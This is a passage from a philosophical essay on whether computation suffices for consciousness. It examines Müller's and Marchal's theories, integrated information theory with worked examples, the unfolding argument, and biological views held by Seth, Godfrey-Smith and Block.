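Müller also responds to the worry that Boltzmann brains could outnumber ordinary observers. On his view, a person is a pattern, not any one of the objects that carry it, so asking whether you are the ordinary brain or the Boltzmann brain is like asking whether the number five is the fingers of your left hand or of your right. One can still ask what comes next. His answer depends on how compressible each continuation is, not on how many Boltzmann brains there are, and an ordinary morning is more compressible than sudden disintegration.

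McQueen objected that a brain about to disintegrate might already carry traces of its surroundings that it hadn't noticed, just as the insect's nerves might register the edge of the table. Disintegration would then be predictable from the brain's state, and therefore likely. Müller replied that almost all Boltzmann brains arise from random fluctuations and so have states unrelated to their surroundings. This seems a good answer for those brains. But he conceded that people know only part of their own state, and that the theory doesn't yet explain how they should make predictions from the part they know.

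### What Müller's theory leaves open

Müller's *Algorithmic idealism* (*Foundations of Physics*, 2026) applies the theory to a dying patient who has paid a company to scan and simulate them after death, and who asks whether they will really wake up in the simulation. Müller thinks the question has an answer and that the same chances determine it. He concludes that switching off a simulation doesn't in general end the lives of the people in it. Nobody outside the simulation could check either claim, because the simulated patient would report having woken up either way.

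The mathematical model is still provisional. Its observers never forget anything, because their strings only grow. In talk slides on *Algorithmic idealism*, Müller announces a successor called the Parfit graph model for 2026 or 2027. McQueen also asks what the probabilities are probabilities of. If a self moves from one state to another, it looks like a soul, but if there are only states, it is unclear what makes the transition. Müller replies that physicists use quantum probabilities successfully without agreeing on what they mean, though he grants that his own theory doesn't yet have a comparable experimental record.

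The connection with quantum theory is tentative too. In the abstract of the 2019 preprint, Müller says that the theory "predicts" some basic quantum phenomena, but in the published abstract he says only that they "might be understood as consequences of this framework".

Müller's theory partly helps Marchal, because it shows that a measure on abstract patterns can make experience look lawful without assuming matter. But Müller sets aside the question of why anything is conscious, and most of his observer states need not be conscious. He also doesn't suppose that any computation is running anywhere, since he uses Turing machines only to define P. So his theory doesn't support the claim that the computations in arithmetic have experiences.

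The order also comes from the postulate. Müller could have postulated that the next bit is always 0 or 1 with equal probability. That rule is simpler and doesn't depend on a reference machine, but it would make physics impossible. His defence is that Solomonoff's method eventually learns any computable probability rule, so its predictions should agree with those of successful physics wherever physics applies. This is a good reason to think the postulate fits our experience, but it doesn't explain why our experience should follow it rather than the simpler rule.

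### Marchal's route through provability

Marchal instead starts without numerical weights. He asks which statements would have probability one, because they are true in every continuation, and what logic those statements obey. He studies an ideal machine that proves theorems of arithmetic and is never wrong, and writes Bp for "the machine proves p". Numbers can code proofs just as they code runs of a program, so Bp is itself a statement of arithmetic and the machine can prove things about its own proofs.

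The most important fact about B is a theorem that M. H. Löb published in 1955. If the machine proves "if I prove p, then p is true", then it proves p. Marchal explains the proof with a story about an anxious student, but it also works without the story:

1. By Gödel's method for constructing self-referring sentences, there is a sentence k that the machine proves equivalent to "if Bk, then p".
2. The machine can show that if it proves k, it also proves "if Bk, then p". It can show too that if it proves k, it proves Bk. So it proves "if Bk, then Bp".
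3. By assumption, it proves "if Bp, then p". It therefore proves "if Bk, then p".
4. That is equivalent to k, so the machine proves k, and hence also Bk.
5. From Bk and "if Bk, then p", it proves p.

Now let p be a falsehood such as 0 = 1. Then "if the machine proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" means that the machine is consistent. If the machine proved this, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1. So a consistent machine of this kind can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

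This makes Bp a poor way to express "p has probability one". If p is certain, its negation can't be, but the machine can't prove that Bp rules out B not-p, because that would amount to proving its own consistency. Marchal therefore adds conditions that he adapts from the definitions of knowledge in Plato's *Theaetetus*.

| Condition | What Marchal takes it to express |
|---|---|
| Bp and p | The machine knows p |
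| Bp and not B not-p | The machine bets on p |
| Bp and not B not-p and p | The machine bets on p correctly |

Since the machine is never wrong, the same statements meet all three conditions, but the machine can't prove this. For example, it can prove that 1 + 1 = 2, and can prove that it proves it. To prove that this statement meets the betting condition, it would also have to prove that it never proves 1 + 1 ≠ 2, and so that it is consistent, which it can't do. The conditions therefore obey different logics. Marchal can work out many of their laws because in 1976 the logician Robert Solovay found two complete systems for B, one for what the machine can prove about its own proofs and another for everything that is true about them. Marchal suggests that some of the truths the machine can't prove correspond to sensations, which people also can't fully communicate. This is an interpretation,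 since Solovay's theorems don't concern feeling.

Marchal then brings computationalism into the logic by restricting the basic statements to checkable ones of the form "there is a number n such that P(n)", which describe what the dovetailer reaches. The machine can prove every true statement of this kind, so p implies Bp.

### The match with quantum logic

Quantum logic differs from ordinary logic in how "and" and "or" combine. Suppose an electron's spin points up. A sideways measurement will give either left or right, so "up, and either left or right" is true. But no quantum state is both up and left, or both up and right, so "up and left, or up and right" is false. In ordinary logic, these two statements are equivalent.

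In 1974 the logician Robert Goldblatt found a translation from a minimal version of quantum logic into a logic of necessity and possibility. That logic has two principles: whatever is necessary is true, and if p is true, then it is necessary that p is possible. Marchal reads "necessary" as one of the three conditions in the table and finds that, for his basic statements, all three satisfy the second principle. He calls this principle the "Little Abstract Schrödinger Equation" and uses Goldblatt's translation in reverse to obtain three arithmetical quantum logics.

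The principle is easier to derive than its name suggests. Under the betting condition, p is possible if the machine either proves p or doesn't prove not-p. If p is a true basic statement, the machine proves it and can prove that it does, so it proves that p is possible. Because the machine is consistent, it doesn't also prove that p is impossible, so the possibility of p meets the betting condition. This derivation uses only the machine's consistency and its ability to check its own proofs. Unlike the real Schrödinger equation, the principle doesn't describe change over time.

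Finding Goldblatt's principles in arithmetic is weak evidence that arithmetic contains physics, because many things that have nothing to do with quantum mechanics also obey them. For example, the principles hold if "necessary" means "true everywhere within a mile of here" and "possible" means "true somewhere within a mile of here". If it is raining everywhere within a mile, it is raining here. If it is raining here, then every place within a mile of here has rain somewhere within a mile of it. The same is true of any relation that works in both directions and that everything has to itself.

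Marchal's logics also don't fit Goldblatt's completely. Goldblatt's logic lets any theorem be called necessary, which Marchal's logics don't always allow, and Marchal's central principle holds only for basic statements. His argument had led him to expect at least one quantum logic, from the betting condition, but he obtained three different ones. He wrote in 2004 that he didn't know whether this was good or bad news for computationalism. In his thesis he had missed the logic based on knowledge because he wrongly thought it would collapse.

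In *The Universal Numbers. From Biology to Physics*, Marchal (2015) explains Vandenbussche's solution to the first open problem in Marchal's doctoral thesis and states the problems that remained open. The important questions for the comparison with physics are those he had left open in 2004. One is whether his logics satisfy the orthomodular law, which holds in standard quantum logic but not in minimal quantum logic. Another is whether they violate Bell's inequality, which limits how strongly distant measurements can agree if local causes fixed their results in advance.

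### What would count against these theories

Bell's inequality offers the clearest test of Marchal's logics. In the usual experiment, a certain measure of correlation can't exceed 2 if local causes fixed the results. Quantum mechanics allows it to reach 2√2, or about 2.83, and experiments have exceeded 2. If Marchal's logics were proved to keep the measure at or below 2, the logics would conflict with experiment. If they allowed more than 2, that would be encouraging, but values up to 4 are mathematically possible, so only deriving a maximum of 2√2 would match quantum mechanics in particular. It isn't clear how a logic of certainties could produce such a number.

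Marchal would count even a partial failure to recover physics as evidence against computationalism, but a conflict with experiment would first cast doubt on the conditions he chose to define physical certainty. The thought experiments about copying don't show that physical certainty means "Bp and not B not-p" for an ideal theorem-prover, so someone could keep computationalism and look for a better definition. His claim that computationalism is testable would be stronger if he had committed to one of the three logics in advance.

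Müller's theory is hard to test for a different reason. Its most distinctive predictions are about copying and simulation, where there is no public result to check. If a public experiment found a device that reliably solved problems no Turing machine can solve, that would be hard to reconcile with the computable worlds Müller expects observers to find. Nobody has found such a device, but a materialist who thinks the laws of physics are computable wouldn't expect to find one either, so its absence gives no reason to prefer Müller's theory to materialism.

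## The view that consciousness requires a physical causal structure

Suppose a brain is conscious and a laptop running the same program isn't. Consciousness might then need a particular physical implementation, but that doesn't mean it needs primitive matter. A violin, for example, needs a hollow body, and "hollow" describes only how the parts are arranged. The violin needs that arrangement whether its atoms are the bottom level of reality, consist of something more basic, or are appearances to computing minds, as Marchal thinks.

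One can also require primitive matter without requiring any particular implementation. Many materialists think that a system made of neurons, silicon or water tanks could be conscious, provided that it runs the right program and consists of real matter. So evidence that consciousness needs a certain kind of hardware is not by itself evidence for primitive matter. Such evidence would still damage Marchal's argument, because his patient assumes that any universal computer will serve as a new brain.

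### Searle's causal powers

Searle holds that brains cause consciousness in roughly the way that stomachs digest food. Anything else that caused consciousness would need causal powers equivalent to the brain's, and running a program doesn't guarantee those powers. He accepts that a computer could simulate a brain, as it could simulate the weather or airline flights, but argues that the simulation wouldn't by itself produce consciousness, just as a simulated flight doesn't carry anyone anywhere.

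He also contrasts computers with carburettors, which, like Maudlin's valve lifter, have to produce a certain physical effect. Nobody would try to make a carburettor out of pigeons, but trained pigeons could serve as a computer. If consciousness is a physical effect of the brain, then a conscious machine is like a carburettor, and it can be made only from materials that can produce that effect.

The claim that consciousness depends on causal powers is independent of the Chinese Room argument, which concerns what programs lack. Someone could accept that symbol manipulation doesn't guarantee meaning and think a soul supplies it. Someone else could reject the argument, perhaps because they think the room as a whole understands Chinese, and still think pain depends on what neurons do physically. The claim doesn't depend on Searle's wall argument either, since it could be true even if physics settled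 which program every object runs.

Its weakness is that Searle doesn't say which causal powers matter. Brains release chemicals, generate electric fields and give off heat. Until someone says which of these produce experience, we can't tell whether a silicon brain would have the right ones. The comparison with digestion doesn't help much, because although a simulated stomach digests nothing, some simulations do what they simulate. A simulated pocket calculator really does add, for example. According to *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious has to identify a relevant structure that it fails to realise. This seems fair, and Searle doesn't identify one.

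### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) is an attempt to meet it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* describes the properties IIT requires as neither computational nor distinctively biological. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) accepts that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to ours would be conscious in the same sense as we are.

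In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) start from five features that they think every conceivable experience has: it exists for whoever has it, is specific, is a single whole, has definite borders, and has an internal structure. They turn each feature into a requirement on a set of physical units, such as neurons or logic gates. For example, nobody experiences the left side of a room separately from the right side, so the units must have causal power as a whole that they would lack as separate parts. They call this step an inference to a good explanation. It isn't a deduction, so a person can agree that experience is unified and doubt that its physical basis must be unified in the same way.

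What has to be unified is intrinsic cause-effect power, the power of a set of units to affect itself. To find it, an investigator would put the units into every possible state and record how likely each next state is. Anything outside the set counts as background and stays fixed. If the set is now in state s, its power to bring about a next state e is

p(e | s) × log₂ [ p(e | s) / p(e) ],

where p(e) is the average probability of e over all the states the set could have been in. The logarithm measures how far being in s raises the chance of e. The factor in front reduces the result if s could also lead elsewhere. A similar formula measures how strongly the present state points back to a particular cause. The unit for both is the ibit, or intrinsic bit.

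The investigator then cuts the set into parts by replacing some of the signals between them with random noise, and calculates how much power is lost. A cut need not block signals in both directions, since on this theory something that affects the rest without being affected by it isn't a part. The cut that loses the least power, relative to the number of connections it severs, determines the system's integrated information, φ. If some cut loses no power, φ is zero and the system is not one thing.

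### A loop and a line

Two tiny networks can illustrate this. One, the loop, has two units, A and B, which are both off at the start. At each step, A is on if exactly one of B and the input was on at the previous step, and B copies A's previous state. The output is A's state.

The line performs the same task for three steps without feedback. Unit A₁ copies the first input. At the second step, A₂ copies the second input and B₂ copies A₁. At the third, A₃ turns on if exactly one of B₂ and the third input was on. The outputs come from A₁, A₂ and A₃ in turn.

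| Step | Input | Loop | Line | Output of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | A on, B off | A₁ on | on |
| 2 | off | A off, B on | A₂ off, B₂ on | off |
| 3 | off | A on, B off | A₃ on | on |

The outputs also agree for the other seven sequences of three inputs. In both networks, the first two outputs match the first two inputs, and the third output is on if exactly one of the first and third inputs is on.

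When the loop's input is off, A is on and B is off, the next state is certain to be A off and B on. Averaged over the four states the pair could have been in, that state has a probability of ¼, so the pair's power over its next state is 1 × log₂(1 ÷ ¼) = 2 ibits. If noise replaces the signal from A to B, B comes on only half the time. The probability of the expected state then falls from 1 to ½, a loss of 1 × log₂(1 ÷ ½) = 1 ibit. Cutting the signal from B to A also removes 1 ibit, and cutting both removes 2. The calculation for causes gives the same numbers. Every cut therefore loses 1 ibit per connection, and the theory's rule for ties selects the larger total, so φ is 2 ibits. Neither unit has any power over itself alone, since A's next state depends on B and B's on A. The pair is therefore what the theory calls a complex, a set of units with more integrated information than any set that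 overlaps with it.

In the line, A₁ affects B₂ but B₂ sends no signals back, so cutting the signals in that direction changes nothing. Every other grouping of the line's units can also be cut in one direction without changing anything, so φ is zero for all of them. The theory implies that the loop has some minimal experience and the line has none, although their outputs are indistinguishable. Readers who are sure that two logic gates feel nothing will count this against the theory.

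Each subset of a complex's units that has its own irreducible cause and effect adds to the structure, and so does each overlap between these causes and effects. The total, capital Φ, measures how much experience the complex has. Albantakis and colleagues calculate a Φ of 7.65 ibits for a ring of six units, and a Φ in the thousands for six units with a richer pattern of cross-connections.

They also compare three devices that could run a tollbooth by opening the gate after eight coins. All three have three units and go through eight overall states in the same order, but their wiring differs. One has a Φ of 21.01 ibits, another has 3.64, and the third splits into smaller pieces because some of its connections run only one way. This result is stronger than the one for the loop and the line, since even the sequence of overall states is the same. But it doesn't refute a computationalist who agrees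 with Chalmers that a state's parts matter. The three devices' parts depend on one another in different ways, so by his conditions they run different computations.

### A computer that simulates four logic gates

A conventional computer running a simulation is a better test. *Consciousness* (2014), by Tononi and Christof Koch, compares a simulated brain with a simulated giant star, which doesn't bend space-time around the computer. The computer is as real as a brain, but Tononi and Koch suspected that it would break up into many tiny complexes. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), by Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, works this out for a machine small enough to analyse.

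Their target is a network of four logic gates, P, Q, R and S, which affect one another. They designed a basic 117-gate stored-program computer that produces the same outputs. *From cacophony to hierarchy* reports a Φ of 391.25 ibits for the network and less than 6 for the computer. According to *Only what exists can cause* (2022), by Tononi and colleagues, the computer as a whole has a φ of zero. Parts of it, such as the clock and the memory registers, are complexes with trivial structures, and the small value presumably belongs to them. These structures would be the same whatever network the computer was simulating.

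If the theory is right, software makes almost no difference to what an ordinary computer experiences. It would feel as little while simulating a brain as while running a spreadsheet. Findlay and colleagues say their conclusion doesn't depend on what the simulated network does and possibly extends to a simulation of every neuron in a brain.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* denies that the two systems run the same computation, because their algorithms differ. But the computer seems to meet Chalmers's conditions if its memory holds a value for each of the four gates and, from any starting point, these values change over each full cycle as the gates would have. Chalmers and Tononi would then disagree about whether the computer shares the network's experience. Someone who thinks it does could propose treating each simulated gate as one large, slow unit. The theory allows candidate units of every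 size, but a large unit qualifies only if its parts are more integrated together than any smaller group of them. The simulated gates all share one processor, so it is hard to see how each could qualify separately.

The conclusion that the 117 gates lack experience was derived from IIT rather than observed in an experiment, so it can't be better supported than IIT itself. Still, it gives an exact account of what a simulation leaves out, which Searle's claim lacked. It also gives Marchal's patient a reason to ask the doctor how the replacement brain is built. IIT implies that the patient should refuse a conventional computer, but may well be safe with silicon neurons wired as the old ones were.

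### The unfolding argument

The loop and the line are also the basis of the best-known objection to IIT. Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The unfolding argument*, direct it at all "causal structure theories", which identify consciousness with a particular pattern of causes. Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Scientists who test a theory of consciousness rely on what subjects say and do.
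2. For any network with feedback, there is a network without feedback that has the same inputs and outputs.
3. Tests that rely on inputs and outputs can't distinguish the two networks.
4. Measurements of the brain can't settle which network is conscious, because the physical basis of consciousness is the very thing in dispute.

A causal structure theorist who accepts that the network without feedback is conscious whenever it reports experiences must also accept that the theory is false. If the theorist does not accept this, the theory makes a claim that no test could support, and Doerig and colleagues conclude that the theory lies outside science.

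The standard way to remove feedback is to build a fresh copy of the network for every step, as the line does. At one step per millisecond, an unfolded brain would need 3.6 million layers to run for an hour, but the argument requires only that such a brain be possible. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) also concludes that what IIT takes to generate consciousness need not accompany any particular behaviour, so nobody can test the theory's predictions directly.

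Defenders of IIT reject the restriction on evidence. SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020) summarises a published reply that the argument assumes a behaviourist or functionalist view. According to this reply, we can fairly use what we know about the inside of a human being. Researchers could test the theory on people, whose reports they have reason to trust, and then apply it to machines. Albantakis and colleagues cite some evidence of this kind. The cerebellum has several times more neurons than the cerebral cortex but contributes nothing to consciousness, and its modular wiring is the sort that would give a low Φ. Early in deep sleep, when people lose consciousness, the cortex stays active but its regions stop influencing one another effectively.

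This reply seems right about premise 4. Astronomers test theories about the interior of stars on the few stars they can observe well, and nobody objects that a differently built object might shine in the same way. The argument would also rule out every theory that isn't based on behaviour. Different methods can give the same answers, so a computationalist who thinks experience depends on the method is in the same position as Tononi. So is Maudlin, who allows that experience may depend on patterns of causes.

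The critics have a stronger argument about trust in reports. In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) argue that IIT separates experience from everything measurable, so that experience has no effect on what anyone says about it. If so, reports of experience can't be trusted, including the ones on which IIT bases its five features. An unfolded copy of Tononi would report the same features, though according to IIT it would have no experience.

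Tononi can answer that each of us confirms the list by having experiences, without relying on anyone's report. But the unfolded Tononi would write that too. Tononi can also reply, as Clark can about his counterpart in arithmetic, that a being without experience isn't wrong about its experience. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why our reports agree with our experiences. The theory gives experience a causal role in brains like ours, but Tononi can't claim that the report depends on that role.

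### Parts that are silent and parts that are disabled

IIT holds that, as Campero and colleagues put it, "even inactive elements count". Albantakis and colleagues analysed a network of five units with one unit, E, on, off, or disabled (fixed in the off position). When E was off but could still come on, it belonged to the complex and contributed to the structure, though in a different way from when it was on. When E was disabled, the complex shrank to four units and Φ fell by more than two thirds, even though the network was in exactly the same state at that moment as when E was merely off.

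The theory also implies that a cortex with no neurons firing could support an experience, perhaps of empty space or pure presence, as long as the neurons were in working order. If something disabled them, there would be no experience.

This amounts to rejecting Maudlin's supervenience thesis. If asked how an experience could depend on parts that do nothing, Tononi can reply that an experience isn't an activity. *Integrated Information Theory* (Tononi and Boly 2025) describes experience as a structure that exists here and now, not a process or a computation. Causal powers, like the fragility of Klein's wine glass, are present even when nothing exercises them, so disabling an idle part changes the structure and the experience with it.

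Applying this to Olympia takes some guesswork. A block of wood holds the gears of each idle copy of Klara, the machine that originally had the toothache, much as Albantakis and colleagues held E in the off position. If the blocks count as fixed background, the copies are already disabled and Maudlin's extra strip of metal makes no difference. If the blocks belong to the system, the copies are part of what it could do, and jamming them might change its structure. Under the theory, the system's border encloses the set of units with the highest φ, but nobody could calculate this for a machine the size of the solar system.

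On IIT, Olympia probably doesn't have Klara's toothache. Her armature moves along the troughs and influences each copy of Klara at only one point, and the copies hardly influence one another. Cutting such weak links would change the system little. So on IIT, following the right program on every possible tape isn't sufficient for consciousness. Maudlin's contradiction depends on the assumption that it is, so the contradiction doesn't arise.

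However, suppose a drug disabled only the neurons in a person's cortex that were going to stay silent anyway. According to the theory, the person's experience would change, but they would still report that nothing had happened. The critics' objection about reports therefore applies even without imagining a brain with millions of layers.

### Causal power without primitive matter

The theory makes consciousness depend on how a system is wired, but it doesn't assume that the world consists of primitive matter. It does assume a world that doesn't depend on anyone's own experience. Tononi and Boly hold that experience is the only thing that exists in its own right, and they use "physical" to mean only what a conscious observer can establish by observing and manipulating. They describe the universe as "cause-effect power all the way down". *Only what exists can cause* adds that the neurons in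 a conscious brain exist only relative to an observer.

The mathematics does not include such matter either. Albantakis and colleagues say that once the table of probabilities is complete, intrinsic physical properties and laws of nature have no additional role. Two systems with the same table, one made of neurons and the other of silicon, have the same experience whatever neurons and silicon ultimately are.

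IIT therefore avoids Marchal's dilemma about what matter could add. On IIT, a computer can calculate every number in the loop's table, but doing so doesn't give it the loop's wiring. Nothing about the wiring is uncomputable or magical. Marchal can correctly reply that IIT has given up computationalism.

The loop's table has four rows, and arithmetic contains it as surely as it contains any program. He could therefore also ask a harder question, which is why the loop in arithmetic has no experience if only the table matters. Tononi would have to answer that the table describes what happens when someone sets the units to a given state, and nobody can set anything in arithmetic. This answer distinguishes a causal power from a description of one. But a materialist could explain the difference by saying that some stuff has the power, and Tononi and Boly have no such stuff to appeal to. They can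 say only that causal power is real where experience is, and that each of us knows of one case. On their view, something still determines which structures are conscious, but it is neither a program nor a primitive physical substance, and they have to take its existence as given, much as a materialist does with matter.

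## The view that consciousness requires living matter

Integrated information theory gives life no special role, but other writers think that consciousness requires life, or something closely tied to it, which digital computers lack. In *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, Saad uses the term "biological requirement" for the strict claim that having experiences requires having biological states. The best-known views of this kind are less strict, and they differ on what a conscious system needs.

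Marchal's patient could accept much of a biological view of consciousness and ask the doctor for a more detailed program. Such a view conflicts with Marchal's first assumption only if it implies that every digital replacement would fail, however detailed the program.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The main argument against biological views is a thought experiment that the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, traces to Zenon Pylyshyn. Chalmers developed two versions. The first is about "fading qualia", qualia being the felt qualities of experience:

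1. Suppose that experience depends on living neurons, so that a silicon copy of someone's brain would have none.
2. A surgeon replaces the person's neurons one at a time with chips. Each chip responds to every possible input exactly as its neuron did.
3. The rest of the brain receives the same signals as before, so the person thinks, speaks and acts in the same way throughout.
4. Experience must either vanish when the surgeon replaces one particular neuron or fade over many replacements.
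5. It is hard to believe that one neuron out of billions could make all the difference.
6. If experience fades, then at some stage a person who is thinking normally describes a pain as intense when hardly any pain is left. This is also hard to believe.
7. So the supposition is probably false, and the silicon copy is conscious.

The copy might still have different experiences, perhaps seeing blue where the original saw red. Chalmers's "dancing qualia" argument is meant to rule this out. Suppose a silicon controller has the same functional organisation as the brain and a radio link to the same body, and a switch determines which of them is in control. If their experiences differ, flipping the switch back and forth makes an apple look red, then blue, then red again. But since the organisation never changes, the person shows no sign of noticing. Chalmers finds it very implausible that such a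 large change could escape someone who was paying attention. He concludes that "experience is wholly determined by functional organization" (quoted in Godfrey-Smith, *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*).

Even if both arguments succeed, they don't establish computationalism. The chips are connected as the neurons were, so Tononi and Maudlin could both agree that the patient stays conscious. The same conclusion follows for a simulation on an ordinary computer only if, as Chalmers holds, the simulation has the brain's causal organisation.

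### Whether the patient would notice

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth reports the philosopher Ned Block's objection that the argument begs the question. If experience does depend on the material, it changes during the operation, however odd that seems. Seth adds that people don't always notice when their experience changes. There is good evidence for this, since viewers often miss large changes to a scene. But they usually see the change once someone tells them where to look. This couldn't help Chalmers's patient, because noticing the change would alter what the patient says.

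In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Block described a possible real case of people who behave alike but have different experiences. The cone cells in the eye that are mainly responsible for seeing red and green contain two different pigments. One genetic defect puts the first pigment in both kinds of cone, and another puts the second pigment in both. Either defect alone makes it hard to tell red from green. Someone who inherits both has the two pigments swapped, and can tell the colours apart about as well as anyone else. This person would see red things the way others see green ones, given certain assumptions about how the cones connect to later stages of vision, which nobody can test.

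If Block is right about these people, reports are a poor guide to what an experience is like. A computationalist can accept that, because the swap changes which internal state a tomato causes. The case doesn't show that experience could differ between two brains that went through all the same states.

Godfrey-Smith rejects an earlier premise, that a chip could do exactly what a neuron does. He thinks functional similarity is always a matter of degree and small differences add up. If each chip passes on its signal a tenth of a millisecond late, the signal is two milliseconds late after twenty chips. If a later neuron fires only when signals from two routes arrive within one millisecond of each other, and the surgeon has replaced only one of the routes, that neuron stops firing. Experience may therefore change during the operation, "First a little, then a lot", in Godfrey-Smith's words, and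 behaviour may change too.

Seth uses examples from the philosopher Rosa Cao and others to show how much a chip would have to copy. Nitric oxide, which neurons use as a signal, passes freely through cell membranes, so a replacement would have to detect it at an enormous number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to stop harmful chemicals building up inside them, as well as to send signals.

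Chalmers replies that small discrepancies between the chips and the neurons they replace are tolerable because neurons are noisy. A brain could have produced any of a range of results on a given occasion, and a replacement that stays within that range does as well as the brain reliably can. Godfrey-Smith answers that neurons also change through use, so comparing single operations misses how discrepancies accumulate. But the brain's own noise accumulates too. If the chips' errors are no larger than that noise, and the chips also copy the effects of use, they should alter the patient's later life only about as much as chance would have anyway. Godfrey-Smith has shown that matching each neuron's usual firing isn't enough, but not that successful replacement is impossible.

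### Metabolism and brain waves

In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, Godfrey-Smith expects living and digital systems to differ greatly because he argues that a brain's information processing is bound up with the physical activity of its cells. Inside a cell, water molecules hit each larger molecule trillions of times a second. The cell functions by nudging this random motion in useful directions, and it uses energy to keep itself in order. A computer has "no metabolism but a lot of information-processing". In his view, a robot can really learn and perceive, but it does so differently in the fine details, so we have no reason to think it could have experiences much like ours.

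In his 2023 talk he puts more weight on large-scale electrical rhythms, the brain waves that electrodes on the scalp can detect. Neurons signal to particular other neurons, but these slower changes in voltage spread more diffusely. He thinks the combination of the two explains why sights, bodily feelings and mood affect one another and form a single experience at each moment, since anything that disturbs a widespread pattern affects the whole pattern.

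Some of his evidence comes from Bruno van Swinderen's work on fruit flies. In a 2003 experiment, researchers moved a shape through a fly's field of view and recorded brain activity at 20 to 30 cycles a second. This activity depended on reward and was much weaker in a sleep-like state, while a slower wave showed neither effect. In 2020, Martyna Grabowska and colleagues showed flies a large and a small object that flickered at different rates, so that brain activity would show which one a fly was attending to. Flies usually prefer the larger object. When the researchers linked the smaller object with reward by using light to activate a reward circuit, the flies attended to it more, and the fast rhythm synchronised with its flicker.

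These experiments link the rhythm to attention in a brain very unlike ours. They don't show that experience needs the rhythm, or that the rhythm is more than the way a fly's brain computes what to attend to. Block has asked Godfrey-Smith why the flicker of electric lights has no obvious effect on what we experience if such rhythms matter so much, and Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question.

Godfrey-Smith requires a conscious artificial system to have something physically like the rhythms. A program could calculate the rhythms and let every input affect one shared pattern, but he doesn't think that would be enough. If it were, he would only have found a finer substitution level. The system needn't be made of the same materials as a fly, and might not have to be alive, but it would need different hardware from today's computers, whatever program they ran. His view is therefore a kind of functionalism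 that denies computationalism.

### Systems that make themselves

Seth's biological naturalism is the claim that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He starts from the theory that perception is the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals. The brain also guesses the state of the body, mainly to control it, for example by keeping blood pressure within safe limits. Seth thinks this explains why emotions feel good or bad, while visual experiences are of objects laid out in space.

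Seth then traces the need for control down to single cells. A cell makes its own parts and boundary, unlike a car factory, which makes something other than itself. He connects this self-production to perception through free energy, an upper limit on how surprising a system's sensory signals are, given its model of the world. He argues that keeping free energy low links the brain's guesses to how cells stay alive, though he acknowledges that the larger claims about free energy are disputed.

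One can change a computer's software without changing its hardware. Seth finds no such division in brains, where activity alters the connections it runs through and chemistry alters both. This difference is important, but it isn't limited to living things. Seth describes work by Adrian Thompson, who used a process like natural selection to design circuits on reconfigurable chips. Some of the circuits depended on their components' distance from the chip's power supply, and others on the temperature of the room. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, Kleiner objects more generally that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems.

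Copying only the wiring diagram of one of Thompson's chips might produce a circuit that didn't work, but a simulation that included distances, voltages and temperature could predict what the original would do. Similarly, a program for a brain with no division between software and hardware may have to include a lot of chemistry, which would only make the substitution level finer.

Seth grants that what looks like an intrinsic property of living matter might turn out to be a pattern of finer-grained functions, but writes that even then "life would still matter". He doesn't think those functions would have to be computations, since a function such as digestion involves real food by definition. If the version he favours is right, no program would be enough for consciousness, and Marchal's first assumption is false.

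### Simulating a metabolism

Seth thinks a simulated metabolism isn't a metabolism because the computer running it doesn't maintain itself. A real bacterium takes in sugar, breaks it down and uses the energy to rebuild its membrane, and it falls apart if it can't do this. A computer simulating the bacterium changes numbers that stand for sugar and membrane. If the simulated bacterium starves, the computer still draws power from the wall and its chips stay as they were.

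This is right about metabolism, but whether it is right about experience depends on what experience is. Experience could be like digestion, which a simulation doesn't carry out, or like addition, which a simulated calculator really performs. Seth accepts that simulating a brain is guaranteed to produce consciousness only if computation is enough for consciousness. He also rejects the reply that a simulated storm would feel wet to simulated people, because it assumes that simulated people feel things. By the same standard, the fact that a simulated cell isn't alive doesn't show that a simulated brain feels nothing. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* also says that the physical difference alone doesn't show that biology is necessary.

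Seth adds a proposed link between feeling and bodily control. If the link is real, it gives us some reason to compare experience with metabolism. However, a patient can be awake while machines do much of the body's self-maintenance, such as oxygenating and cleaning the blood. The self-maintenance that matters would therefore have to happen in smaller parts of the body, perhaps in the neurons themselves, and it is less clear how a neuron's upkeep would explain why fear feels bad. A robot that had to keep its battery charged and its joints in repair would also have something at stake. Seth allows that such a robot could regulate itself without producing itself as a cell does, so he needs to explain why self-production is what matters.

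### The mechanism under the computation

Block's *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (listed among his 2026 publications) depends on a distinction between roles and realisers. A role is a pattern of causes and effects, and a realiser is whatever physically fills it. Glass and dry biscuit, for example, both fill the role of being fragile, but through different molecular structures. Computationalists hold that filling the right role is enough for experience. Block thinks they have neglected the possibility that experience depends on the biological mechanisms that fill the role in us. If so, a digital copy could have every state the program requires and still lack experience, because different mechanisms would fill the role.

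Block suggests that one mechanism might be the way neurons keep switching between electrical and chemical signals. SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), a blog post about the article, says that Block considers whether chemical synapses are special because they let one neuron inhibit another, but admits that some electrical synapses do this too. He also considers learning, which depends on chemical synapses in living brains. Godfrey-Smith agrees that a purely electrical brain might find it hard to rewire itself through experience. But he takes this as a reason to expect the switching in any complex nervous system, and doesn't see what the switching would explain about conscious experience. SelfAwarePatterns sums up the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau's reaction as "Where's the mechanism?"

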